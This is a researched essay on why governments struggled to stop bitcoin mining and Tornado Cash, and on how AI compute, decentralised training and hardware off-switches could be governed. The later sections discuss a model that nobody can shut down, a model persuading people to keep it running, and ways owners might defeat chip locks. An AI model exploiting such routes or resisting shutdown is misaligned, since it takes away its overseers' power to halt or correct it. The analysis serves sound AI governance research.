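Governments can find bitcoin miners more easily than botnets, which hide in other people's computers, because miners fill warehouses with noisy machines and run up enormous electricity bills. On 21 May 2021 a committee of China's State Council announced a crackdown on bitcoin mining and trading, citing financial risk. Provinces carried it out over the following weeks. Sichuan, where miners used cheap hydroelectric power, told electricity companies to cut off 26 suspected mining operations by 20 June.

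The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates where mining takes place from the internet addresses of miners who belong to certain pools. Its figures show how the global shares changed:

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

Bitcoin's total computing power fell by 38% in June, according to Cambridge. From its peak in mid-May to its low in early July, it fell by about half, the largest loss in Bitcoin's history. Blocks slowed to an average of almost 14 minutes in the second half of June. On 3 July the software automatically made mining 28% easier, the largest such cut ever, and blocks soon sped up again. Payments continued throughout, though they were slower for a few weeks.

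By December the network had as much computing power as before the ban. Part of the growth came from new machines, and part from machines that owners had shipped out of China. Many of these went to the United States, and others to Kazakhstan, which was close and had cheap coal power. The extra demand strained Kazakhstan's electricity grid, and the government rationed power to miners. In January 2022 the government also shut down the internet during mass protests, which knocked the country's miners offline.

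The 0% for China is almost certainly wrong. Cambridge's estimate for September 2021 jumped to 22%, and nobody could have rebuilt that much capacity in a month. Cambridge attributes the jump to miners who had stayed in China and hidden their location by connecting through foreign addresses, then became less careful. Some of the mining that seemed to return had probably never left. The pools that supplied the data accounted for well under half of all mining, so the other figures are uncertain too.

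Mining in China has continued since then. Reuters reported in November 2025 that China's share of mining was about 14%, using data from the mining company Luxor. It also found operators in Xinjiang who had started mining because electricity there was cheap and plentiful.

China's ban was a partial success if the aim was to reduce mining on its own territory, because months later its share of the world's mining was still less than half its earlier level. The ban did little to Bitcoin, partly because the authorities mostly cut off the power and let owners keep the machines. The machines earn money wherever there is electricity, so owners will move them to another country that allows mining. Confiscating or destroying the machines would have done more lasting damage, because manufacturers would have needed time to replace roughly half of the world's supply.

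### A program on the sanctions list

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hides where coins came from. Suppose Leo wants to pay for something without revealing his savings:

1. Leo sends exactly 10 ether to a contract that accepts only deposits of that size. His software creates a secret and gives the contract a scrambled version of it.
2. Hundreds of other people deposit 10 ether into the same contract.
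3. Later, Leo uses a new account with no link to his name. He gives the contract a mathematical proof that he knows the secret behind one of the deposits, without showing which one.
4. The contract checks the proof, makes sure nobody has used that deposit before, and pays 10 ether to the new account.

An observer can see the deposits and withdrawals but cannot match them. This protects honest people's privacy and is equally useful to thieves. In May 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the main contracts, so nobody has been able to alter or delete them since.

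On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury added Tornado Cash to its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said people had used the service to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group. The $7 billion was closer to the total that had ever passed through the contracts, including legitimate money. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York later put the criminal share at more than $1 billion (*Tornado Cash Founder Roman Storm Knowingly Operated a Money Transmitting Business*).

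Companies reacted at once. GitHub removed the code and suspended the developers' accounts. Circle froze about $75,000 in dollar coins held in the contracts. The main website went offline, and two companies that connect many wallets to Ethereum stopped passing on requests to the contracts. People who knew how could still send transactions to the contracts directly. Sanctioning a program also proved awkward. Someone used it to send small amounts of ether to celebrities, who could not refuse the money and so had technically received funds from a sanctioned source.

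### Leaving transactions out of blocks

Ethereum's block producers also reacted, although no official had publicly told them to. Most validators buy their blocks from specialist builders through intermediaries called relays. The most popular relay, run by the company Flashbots, refused blocks containing transactions with sanctioned addresses. On 21 November 2022, relays with this policy delivered about 79% of Ethereum's blocks, according to the tracking site MEV Watch.

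The remaining 21% were enough for Leo to withdraw his funds quickly. If each new block has a 21% chance of coming from someone willing to include his withdrawal, he waits an average of about five blocks (1 ÷ 0.21), or roughly a minute at 12 seconds a block. His chance of still waiting after ten minutes is about one in 130,000. Even if 99% of blocks had excluded him, his average wait would have been 20 minutes.

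Toni Wahrstätter and colleagues found that the average wait for a Tornado Cash transaction rose from 15.8 seconds to 29.3 seconds between August and November 2022. Blocks that excluded such transactions were common, but the added delay was barely noticeable to users.

This fell short of a freeze like the one on Sui, because Ethereum's validators still accepted other people's blocks that contained Tornado Cash transactions.

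By February 2023 the share of blocks from these relays had fallen below half, as validators switched to relays without the policy. But some builders had started leaving the transactions out themselves, so filtering declined less than the relays' share did. Late that year, by Wahrstätter's count, such builders produced about 72% of blocks from the builder market.

### What happened to use

The contracts kept running, so the sanctions are better judged by their effect on use. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that the money flowing in fell by 68% in the 30 days after the announcement. The sanctions also made the service less private for those who stayed. Leo's privacy depends on how many other deposits his could be confused with, so if two thirds of depositors leave, his deposit becomes easier to trace.

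The sanctions' effect faded. Deposits in the first half of 2024 came to about $1.9 billion, roughly 50% more than in all of 2023, according to the data company Flipside. A higher price for ether explains some of the increase. In March 2024, with the sanctions still in force, the tracing company Elliptic reported that the Lazarus Group had gone back to using Tornado Cash. The sanctions had driven away many people who cared about American law and had made the service less convenient for a time for the North Korean hackers they were aimed at, but those hackers could still use it.

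### The courts reject one target and pursue another

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury in a case funded by the exchange Coinbase. On 26 November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in their favour. The law allows the president to block "property" in which a foreign person or group has an interest. The judges held that contracts nobody can change are not property, because nobody can own them or keep anyone else from using them. They acknowledged that criminals were exploiting this gap in the law and said closing it was up to Congress. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on 21 March 2025.

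The reasoning is narrow because it depended on the developers having given up control in 2020, so it would not protect a program that someone can still alter. Arbitrum's token holders became a target for a court order because they had a kind of power that nobody has over Tornado Cash's main contracts.

The ruling also did not end the criminal cases against the people who had written them. A Dutch court sentenced one developer, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months for money laundering in May 2024, and he appealed. In the United States, prosecutors charged Roman Storm, another founder, with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money transmitting business. In August 2025, after a four-week trial, a jury convicted him of the last charge and could not agree on the other two.

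In March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry Storm on both charges, according to The Block's *US prosecutors seek October 2026 retrial for Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm* (2026). Storm had asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him. Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reported that at an April hearing on that request, a prosecutor seemed to suggest that anyone whose money had mixed with criminals' money might also be liable. That would extend the case from a developer to every honest user. On 25 August, with the request still undecided, Failla set the second trial for 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

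The contracts will keep running whatever the jury decides. A conviction could still discourage people from writing similar programs or running websites that make them easier to use.

### Machines, operators, users and code

| Acting on | Worked best when | Usual way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | the software depended on them, as Napster's and GameOver Zeus's did | other people publish a similar program |
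| Machines | they were too large or power-hungry to hide | owners move them, or disguise their location |
| Users | they had something to lose and a legal alternative | determined users stay |
| Code | companies stood between the code and its users | users connect to the code directly |

Governments had the most success when they targeted a network's operators. This approach depends on whether the machines can keep working usefully without the people who give them instructions. The GameOver Zeus botnet had hundreds of thousands of machines in many countries, but one small group controlled them, and they had no way to switch to another controller. Once investigators cut that group off, the network's size did not matter. Ethereum's node operators can install new software by themselves, so removing its best-known developers would not have the same effect.

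In each case, pressure on users and on code worked on people and companies with a reputation or a bank account to protect, but much less on committed criminals. That can be enough to make something less common, but not to stop damage that a few determined users can do, as with a stolen fortune or, potentially, a dangerous AI model.

Moving abroad helped only some of those who tried it. The owner of Kazaa, a file-sharing program that many people adopted after Napster closed, registered in the Pacific island state of Vanuatu and ran its business from Australia. An Australian court found it liable in 2005, and the next year it agreed to pay record companies more than $100 million. Bogachev stayed out of reach in Russia but lost his network because its servers, relays and victims were in countries that cooperated. Bitcoin's miners did best because mining was legal in the countries they moved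 to, and some of those countries wanted it.

Whether operators can escape a shutdown by moving abroad therefore depends less on how many countries there are than on whether any suitable one is willing to host them. Police in a dozen countries willingly acted together against bank thieves, and no country offered the botnet a legal home. A group of countries that wanted to halt AI compute could find the largest clusters of AI chips more easily than China found mining machines, because the clusters are harder to hide. But if the group only switched off the power and let the owners keep the chips, a single country outside the group with enough electricity could host them.

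## How does AI compute differ from these networks?

A bitcoin mining machine can work almost alone. It needs electricity and an ordinary internet connection, so miners who left China could start again in other countries. The chips that train a leading AI model have to work together. In the usual process, as described in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips analyse a batch of data, slightly adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its answers), and share the adjustments with one another. They repeat this several times a second, so companies normally put them in one data centre and connect them with very fast cables.

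### Large sites are easy to find

At the end of 2025, the largest AI sites each had about as much computing power as 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the power capacity of two large sites as 350 megawatts for xAI's Colossus in Memphis and 240 megawatts for OpenAI's site in Abilene. The companies planned to expand them to 1.5 and 1.2 gigawatts, which is comparable to the world's most power-hungry aluminium smelters. Construction has continued since then, so today's largest sites are probably bigger.

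Nobody could disguise a site like this as an ordinary warehouse, and its owner could not quickly move it abroad. To stop a training run there, a government could cut the power or order the company to halt the run.

Stopping all AI compute would be a much larger job. The largest site held less than 2% of the worldwide total, which Epoch AI counted as the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s. Even if every site were that large, there would be more than 50 of them.

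A company can also spread one training run over several sites. Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from training by a community of volunteers or paid participants over the internet. One order to the company could stop a run across a dozen sites because the company owns them all, but there may be nobody to give such an order to when hundreds of people own the machines.

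Chip supply is another point of control that blockchains mostly lack. Vance-Law and Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center concluded in October 2026 that chip manufacturing and the largest training runs remain concentrated, while working alternatives exist for every other part of AI. Restricting chip supply would limit new sites, but chips that people already own would keep working.

### A copied model cannot be recalled

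Ethereum's participants could return The DAO's money by editing their shared record, but a trained model is a file, and each copy works without the others. If someone steals a copy, deleting the original and shutting down the owner's data centre won't stop the stolen copy from working.

A trained model's file is tiny compared with the site that produced it. A model with 72 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 144 gigabytes. Someone could send it over a 200-megabit-per-second connection in about an hour and a half, store it on a portable drive and run it on a single server with eight recent AI chips. A model with a trillion weights would take about 22 hours to send over the same connection.

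Buterin's test of cutting a system in half gives different results for training a model and running a finished one:

| | Mining bitcoin | Training a leading model | Running a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between machines | Very little | Fast and nearly constant | Only between machines that share one copy |
| If the network splits in two | Two conflicting records | Training stops, or two different models result | Any half with a complete copy carries on |
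| Repair afterwards | Participants can change the record | The owner can delete the model if nobody has copied it | Nobody can recall the copies |

A leaked model is therefore more like a film on BitTorrent than stolen ether. Stopping a model also would not undo damage someone had already done with it, such as an attack on a hospital's computers. A halt is most useful before anyone has finished, copied or misused a dangerous model.

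A mistaken halt does less lasting damage to a training run than to a payment network, where it can trap everyone's money. Engineers regularly save a copy of an unfinished model so they can restart from it. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Agora* that Meta's training of Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A halt of several weeks would be expensive, but the developers could resume from the last saved copy. Halting models that people already rely on would be more disruptive.

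### Training over the ordinary internet

Some developers train models on machines that belong to different people and communicate over the ordinary internet. This would be far too slow if the machines exchanged every weight adjustment after every batch. Epoch AI calculated that training DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion weights, this way would take about 5,000 years at an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each exchange would take about eight days, and the training involved roughly 235,000 of them.

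Developers have found ways to communicate less often and send less each time. Covenant-72B, the largest run of this kind that anyone had completed by March 2026, used both. As Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, explain, training went in rounds:

1. Every participant started with the same copy of the model and trained it separately for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes.
2. The participant's software worked out how much each weight had changed. From every block of 4,096 changes it kept the 64 largest, and it rounded each of those to one of four values.
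3. It saved what it had left out and added most of that to the next round's changes, so that small but persistent changes eventually got through.
4. A program called a validator tested the participants' updates and selected up to 20 of them.
5. Everyone downloaded the selected updates and applied their average, which gave all the participants the same model again.

Each of the 64 values needs 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position in the block, so all 64 take 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 changes at the usual 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. The exchange took around 70 seconds per round, so the chips spent about 94.5% of their time training.

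In that method, every participant needs enough memory for the whole model. Pluralis Research, a company that wants to use ordinary graphics cards, instead splits the model between machines. Avraham and colleagues divided a model with 8.6 billion weights into seven stages, with one stage on each machine. Coordinating programs passed text through one machine per stage and compressed the data between stages about 100-fold. The weights on machines with the same stage gradually diverged during training, so every 20 steps those machines averaged 5% of their weights, a different 5% each time.

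Splitting a model this way gets easier as models grow. If developers double a model's width, the data passing between stages doubles but the computation within each stage quadruples, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

These methods waste some computing power. Pluralis's run was 63% as efficient as a comparable run on H100s in a data centre. Epoch AI reports that, for methods like Covenant's, using eight groups of machines instead of one has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a third. By a simple extrapolation, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computing as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

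### The largest runs so far

The table lists the main runs that trained a new model over the internet. A token is a word or part of a word. The compute figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B are rough estimates that assume six calculations per weight for each token.

| Run | Developer | Weights | Tokens | Calculations | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved in advance; up to 14 at once |
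| Consilience, first run, 2025 | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | About 29 × 10²² | Approved in advance |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | Covenant AI, on its Templar network | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 48 × 10²² | Open; about 17 contributed to an average round |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | Open to machines that passed checks; about 60 at once |

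Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips, and at least 70 participants contributed at some point. Authorities could find 17 owners of such equipment far more easily than they could find Bitcoin's miners. Pluralis came closer to the popular idea of hobbyists training a model over the internet on home computers. Over 40 days, 330 machines contributed, most of them using consumer graphics cards.

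For INTELLECT-2 in 2025, Prime Intellect instead took an existing model with 32 billion weights and had more than 800 machines generate practice answers for further training. This work suits the internet well because a machine can still generate useful answers when its copy of the model is a few training steps out of date. For the larger INTELLECT-3, the company went back to a centralised setup.

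The quality of these models varies widely. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a conventionally trained model from 2023, scored 65.6%. In the same comparison, the version of Consilience that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2%, no better than guessing among four answers.

### How far behind the frontier?

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, finished later, did not close that gap because it is within the range Epoch AI had already counted. The largest active network, Templar, was about 300 times less powerful than a leading data centre.

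Training over the internet has been growing faster, however. Epoch AI found that the largest such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in five or six years.

Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely to happen by 2030. It considers the technical problems solvable but expects getting enough chips to be the main difficulty. As a guide, it looked at the largest existing networks of independently owned machines. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in about 100 days. A network with as much money invested in it as Bitcoin could train a model at the frontier of late 2025, but by the time anyone built it, leading developers would probably be training more advanced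 models.

A model can be dangerous without being the most advanced. Rules that governments enforce through large data centres would miss any model that people could train without one, and those models are getting larger.

### The No-Off Problem

In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) considers what would happen if internet training did reach the frontier. Long works at Pluralis and later co-authored the report on its 2026 run, so he has a stake in this kind of training.

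Long doubts that volunteers would supply enough chips. Folding@home's two million devices had less than a hundredth of the computing power of the H100s that Meta alone planned to own by the end of 2024. He therefore proposes paying participants with part-ownership of the model. They would receive credentials in proportion to the computing they contributed and could sell these to people who wanted to use the model. Each credential would work once and then return to the participants, who could sell it again (Long, 2024, *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*). The finished model would remain spread across their machines.

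A company can stop an ordinary model by switching off its servers. Long points out that a model spread over many owners would keep running as long as the machines still online could hold all of it. To stop it, he writes, "all participants must agree" to withdraw their machines within a short time. This slightly overstates the requirement, because the model stops as soon as any part of it is missing, but it is nearly true if many machines hold each part.

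Suppose a model has ten parts, and 100 machines hold each one. If each machine's owner independently has a 95% chance of switching it off, only about 50 of the 1,000 machines will remain, but there is a 94% chance that they still hold a complete model, which would run slowly. If each owner has a 99% chance of switching off, that chance falls to about 1%. By comparison, a voting blockchain with 1,000 equal validators stops when 334 of them leave.

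Someone who knew which machines held which part of the model could stop it by switching off fewer machines. Switching off the 100 machines that held one part would be enough, unless someone loaded a spare copy of that part onto other machines.

A voluntary shutdown is less likely because owners who left would give up their earnings, and Long notes that potential newcomers would also have to turn down the chance to earn money. The first departures might even make staying more attractive, because users' payments would be shared among fewer machines. Long adds that a sufficiently capable model might persuade people to contribute more machines, even if it were not self-aware.

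Long suggests one emergency measure. Outsiders who thought a training run was dangerous could keep joining it and submitting bad updates until they ruined the model. This could work if the network checked only some of the updates and punished cheats by taking their deposits, because a government could afford to lose the deposits. If the network could check every update cheaply, he thinks physically disrupting communications might be the only option left. Submitting bad updates would not stop a model that had already finished training, and a rival could do the same to ruin a harmless one.

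### What Bitcoin's electricity use shows

Long cites Bitcoin mining as evidence that payment could attract enough hardware. Mining used about 17.12 gigawatts in 2022, while 350,000 H100s at full power would use 0.24 gigawatts. His arithmetic is correct. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 350,000 of them would draw about 0.245 gigawatts. His Bitcoin figure is an estimate of 150 terawatt-hours for the year, divided by the year's 8,760 hours. That estimate could be off by 50 terawatt-hours in either direction, so Bitcoin used between 48 and 95 times as much power as the chips would.

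The comparison is good evidence that strangers in many countries will buy and run machines at a very large scale if a protocol pays them. But it is between a worldwide network and one company's chips, and it leaves out the electricity used to cool those chips and run their supporting equipment. It is also out of date, since Colossus alone had a capacity of 350 megawatts by late 2025.

Bitcoin's electricity use also overstates how much AI training the same money could buy. Mining machines do only one kind of calculation and cannot train models, so participants would have to buy different chips, which cost far more per watt. Epoch AI valued all of Bitcoin's mining equipment and sites at about $30 billion, roughly the price of a single gigawatt-scale AI site. By that measure, a network as successful as Bitcoin could match one of the largest AI sites but would not be dozens of times larger. Its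 chips would still have to communicate over slow connections, which hinder AI training but hardly affect mining.

A shared AI model would also be harder to fund than Bitcoin. Bitcoin's software creates new coins for miners, whereas a shared model would have to earn money from users, who could choose a competitor's model.

### Would shared training lower the total risk?

Long calls the No-Off Problem the most significant long-term risk of his proposal, but still expects it to make AI safer overall. He worries about a few companies controlling models that everyone depends on. If most pupils learned from AI tutors, for example, those companies could shape how a generation saw the world. Under shared ownership, smaller countries and individuals could contribute chips and have some say in how a model behaved. Developers would also have less reason to race each other, because they could build a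 better model by pooling their chips.

Long also argues that openness would make hidden dangers easier to find, since everyone could see the training data and methods. And because nobody would have all the weights, changing a model would need the group's approval, so nobody could secretly remove its safeguards.

Both that last argument and his payment scheme depend on nobody being able to extract the weights. Anyone who obtained them all could run the model more cheaply in one data centre, which would make the participants' credentials worthless. Long's standard is that extracting a usable model should take more computing power than training one from scratch. He left the technical details out of his 2024 paper and proposed a method with colleagues in 2025, but no large run has yet shown that it withstands determined attackers. In Pluralis's 2026 run, outside contributors never held the whole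 model, but the company had machines at every stage and regularly saved copies, so it could have assembled the model itself.

If the protection failed, anyone with the weights could remove the safeguards and run the model privately. Working protection would prevent this, but it would also make a shutdown harder, because the credentials would keep their value and participants would have a strong financial reason to keep a dangerous model running.

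Keeping the weights secret also limits the openness that Long hopes for. He argues that people learn more about a model from how its developers trained it than from its weights. But a list of training data does not let researchers predict everything a model will do, and they need the weights to examine its internal workings directly. Long also overstates his case when he claims that public methods would remove the whole risk of models with deliberately hidden behaviour, because, as he acknowledges elsewhere in the paper, a dishonest participant could try to alter a model's behaviour by submitting false updates.

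His argument that shared training would reduce racing is weak for now, because pooled chips are far from matching those of the largest companies. His earlier essay also imagines groups competing for contributors and perhaps sabotaging each other's training runs. This would still be a race, but with more competitors, and fewer people would be able to stop it.

Shared control could also turn into control by one party. Ownership would depend on how much computing people contributed, and Long notes that owners of large data centres could take part. One such owner could end up with most of the credentials. If those carried votes, that owner could control the model much as Sun controlled Steem.

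Long may still be right that shared training would reduce some risks, especially the concentration of power in a few companies. But he does not estimate how large those benefits are compared with the danger of a model that nobody can stop, which matters more as models become more capable.

### Who could stop the existing networks?

The No-Off Problem has not yet arisen in these training runs, because each has depended on a few organisations. Avraham and colleagues write that Pluralis's run "was not decentralized". Only Pluralis's machines held the first and last stages, so the company could have stopped training immediately by switching them off.

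It could also have used the Authorizer, a program that controlled which machines could join. The Authorizer gave each machine a short-lived credential, and other machines would not communicate with one whose credential had lapsed. The credential expired, like Tor's list of relays, but one company controlled the renewals. The Authorizer rejected 99.98% of about 3.3 million requests to join, mostly because the run was full. Many of these were repeat attempts, and 208 of the 612 applicants eventually got in.

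With this design, Pluralis could halt a dangerous run within minutes. But a court could order it to do so, and an attacker who took over the Authorizer could decide who participated.

Training the Covenant-72B model depended on a validator to choose updates, the company Cloudflare to store them, and the Bittensor blockchain to coordinate and reward participants. A failure of any of these could have interrupted the training. But Covenant AI has since published the finished weights, so people could still use the model even if all three were stopped.

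Bittensor pays people in its own coin, TAO, for providing AI services. Its operators had already halted it during a theft on 2 July 2024. The thief began emptying users' wallets at 19:06 UTC, and the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind the network, noticed the unusual transfers at 19:26. At 19:41 it put the validators behind a firewall in what it called "safe mode", so that no other nodes could connect to the chain, according to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024). This stopped all transactions 35 minutes after the theft began.

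The thief still got about 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million. The blockchain had worked correctly, but some users had downloaded a fake version of its software, which sent their private keys to the thief. Protos' *‘Decentralized’ AI network Bittensor halted in response to $8M hack* put "decentralized" in quotation marks. Transactions had still not resumed about 35 hours after the last one.

The foundation could act so quickly because Bittensor lets only approved validators produce blocks. Other people can run nodes and check the record, but owning TAO does not entitle them to become validators. This was still the case in August 2026, according to Bittensor's *Chain consensus*, although its developers planned to let TAO holders choose the validators within about a year. The power to halt the chain would then pass from the foundation to whoever held enough of the stake.

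In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor in a dispute over who controlled the network. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Three people managed the multisignature wallet that approved upgrades, and Dare alleged that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled all three. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending Covenant's rewards. Steeves replied that he had no power to do that, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. The approved validators and the three-person wallet support Dare's complaint that few people control the network, but they do not show that one person does.

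The 2024 halt stopped Bittensor's payments, but it gave the foundation no control over the AI chips, which belonged to other people. The owners could have kept their chips running or moved them to another network, as Covenant AI later planned to do with its training. To stop the computing itself, a group would need to control the chips or their electricity.

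## How could AI compute be hard to seize and still possible to halt?

Any government can cut the power to a data centre on its territory, but it can also seize the building by force and keep the machines running for its own purposes. Several researchers have proposed chips that would work only with regularly renewed permission from a group. The group could halt the machines from anywhere by declining to renew permission, and a government that seized them could not keep them running for long without the group's permission.

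### Three signatures a week

Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, sketched the simplest version. He was answering critics who thought that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, which would leave little time to build defences. Buterin's first choice was to make people and companies legally liable for harm their AI systems cause. If he were convinced that the world needed something stronger, he would want the ability to cut its available compute by 90% to 99% for one or two years. The scheme would work roughly as follows:

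1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices.
2. Each week, three major international bodies sign a permission to run. At least one of them has no military ties.
3. Owners download the signatures, and the trusted chip checks them and lets the hardware run for another week.
4. If any of the three bodies declines to sign, the hardware stops when the current week ends.

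The same three signatures would work on every device. If the bodies wanted to punish Brazil by switching off only its data centres, they would still have to publish signatures for everyone else, and Brazilian owners could copy them. To stop Brazil's chips, the bodies would have to stop their own member countries' chips too. Buterin adds that the hardware could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain. This would prevent the bodies from announcing a halt and then secretly giving signatures to a favoured army.

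He cares about this because he thinks militaries are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety laws. All-or-nothing signatures would make such exemptions difficult. But they would also prevent the bodies from sparing a hospital's machines during a halt, or from switching off only a stolen chip.

Buterin would use the power only after warning signs that a nearly superintelligent system was starting to do things that risked catastrophe. He calls the scheme a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop in five years.

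His one-paragraph proposal leaves open how a chip would track which week it is. If the chip relied on a clock, an owner who froze the clock could use one old signature forever. If it counted calculations instead, an owner could leave spare chips switched off, save a year of published signatures, and then run the chips during a halt by using the signatures one after another.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

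Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a lock that old permissions could not open. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would work like this:

1. The block generates a random number that it has almost certainly never used before, and the chip's owner sends this number to an authoriser.
2. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
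3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or directing data.

Nobody can use a licence twice, because the next request contains a different number. But the authoriser can now choose which chips receive licences, so this design loses the all-or-nothing protection that Buterin wanted.

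The large number of blocks is meant to defeat physical tampering. An attacker with a specialised tool might edit one circuit, but unlocking a chip would take thousands of precise edits, none of which could damage the working parts nearby. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in a chip like Nvidia's H100.

Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Resisting a national government is more ambitious, because a government may help design or make the chips and may know of weaknesses in the cryptography.

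Someone who stole the authoriser's private key could issue unlimited licences. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign, and giving each batch of chips its own key so that one theft does not unlock them all. But if one country's chips came mostly from one batch, separate keys would also let the signers halt most of that country's chips while leaving other countries' chips running.

Destroying the key would be worse for honest owners, because every chip that depended on it would stop permanently. Keeping backups in several places reduces this danger, but each backup could also be stolen. Petrie would also build the matching public keys into the chip's circuits so that owners could not substitute their own. Fixed circuits cannot be updated, so a captured signer would be hard to replace. Tor's developers, by contrast, removed the keys of a possibly compromised authority with a software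 update.

A broken internet connection is easier to deal with. Licences could last several days, and owners could use a satellite link or carry the licences to the data centre on a storage device. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences whose expiry could leave a chip working at reduced capacity instead of stopping it completely.

### Giving several countries a veto

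Neither design settles who should sign. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) considers dividing control of the "start switch" for large training runs among several parties, such as regulators, independent auditors and an international body. Chips would begin a job only after every party had signed it. The signers would therefore judge each large run separately, whereas Buterin's three bodies would decide only whether the world's industrial AI hardware could run for another week.

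Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme situations. Their precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until authorised people unlock it. The United States fitted these locks to weapons it stationed in allied countries in the 1960s, so a host that seized a weapon could not simply use it. One government controlled those codes, whereas rival governments would have to share control of AI chips, and each could use its veto to block harmless projects or demand favours. The signers would also need details about each training run, which companies and armies want to keep secret.

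*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes a more elaborate device called a flexHEG. It would seal an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that could monitor everything entering and leaving the chip. This processor could prove, for example, that a training run had stayed below an agreed size without revealing anything else about it. It could also block a job that broke the rules.

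If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. The tamper detector would be separate from the second processor, so that nobody could trigger this self-destruction remotely.

Some of the parts already exist. Companies sell chips with "confidential computing", which encrypts data while the chip processes it and can confirm which software is running. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that even the most advanced of these systems depend on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any one can expose a model's weights. Petrie and colleagues expect that enclosures able to resist national governments, and their software, could take several years to develop, but suggest that early versions could rely on ordinary locks, seals and security cameras.

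A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), considers how countries could share the keys. In its basic scheme, a few major countries or blocs must all sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after perhaps three months, and chips lock if they have not received a new set by then.

With only these provisions, any one country could threaten to shut down everyone's chips unless it got its way. The report therefore proposes letting a majority extend the existing rules when the full group cannot agree on new ones. But this would let a majority cheat. Suppose three countries agree on stricter rules, and two of them secretly sign an extension of the old ones. Their data centres could keep using the old rules while the third country followed the new ones. Signing devices that rejected conflicting versions might prevent this,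 but nobody has worked out the details.

A more serious danger is that one country might find a way to unlock its own chips and then refuse to renew everyone else's, leaving it the only country with working AI hardware. Buterin's scheme has the same weakness, because any one of the three bodies can stop the rest of the world. Halting chips by withholding renewal is safe only if it also halts the chips of whoever withholds it.

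The report also suggests a "bill of rights" to make a halt less drastic. Chips without current permission could still run approved models, or work in groups too small to be dangerous. A hospital could keep using its existing AI system while large training runs stopped. But these guaranteed uses would be hard to change later, so a loophole in them might be permanent.

### Dividing the machines

Countries could also divide the hardware itself, since companies can already spread one training run across distant sites. Suppose three countries each host a third of a cluster. A government that seized its third could still use it, but a training run that takes the full cluster three months would take at least nine. The other two countries could also keep running their shares, so no country could halt the whole cluster alone. If the chips at all three sites also needed signatures from all three countries,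 any country could stop the whole cluster by withholding its signature, and a seized site would stop when its permission ran out.

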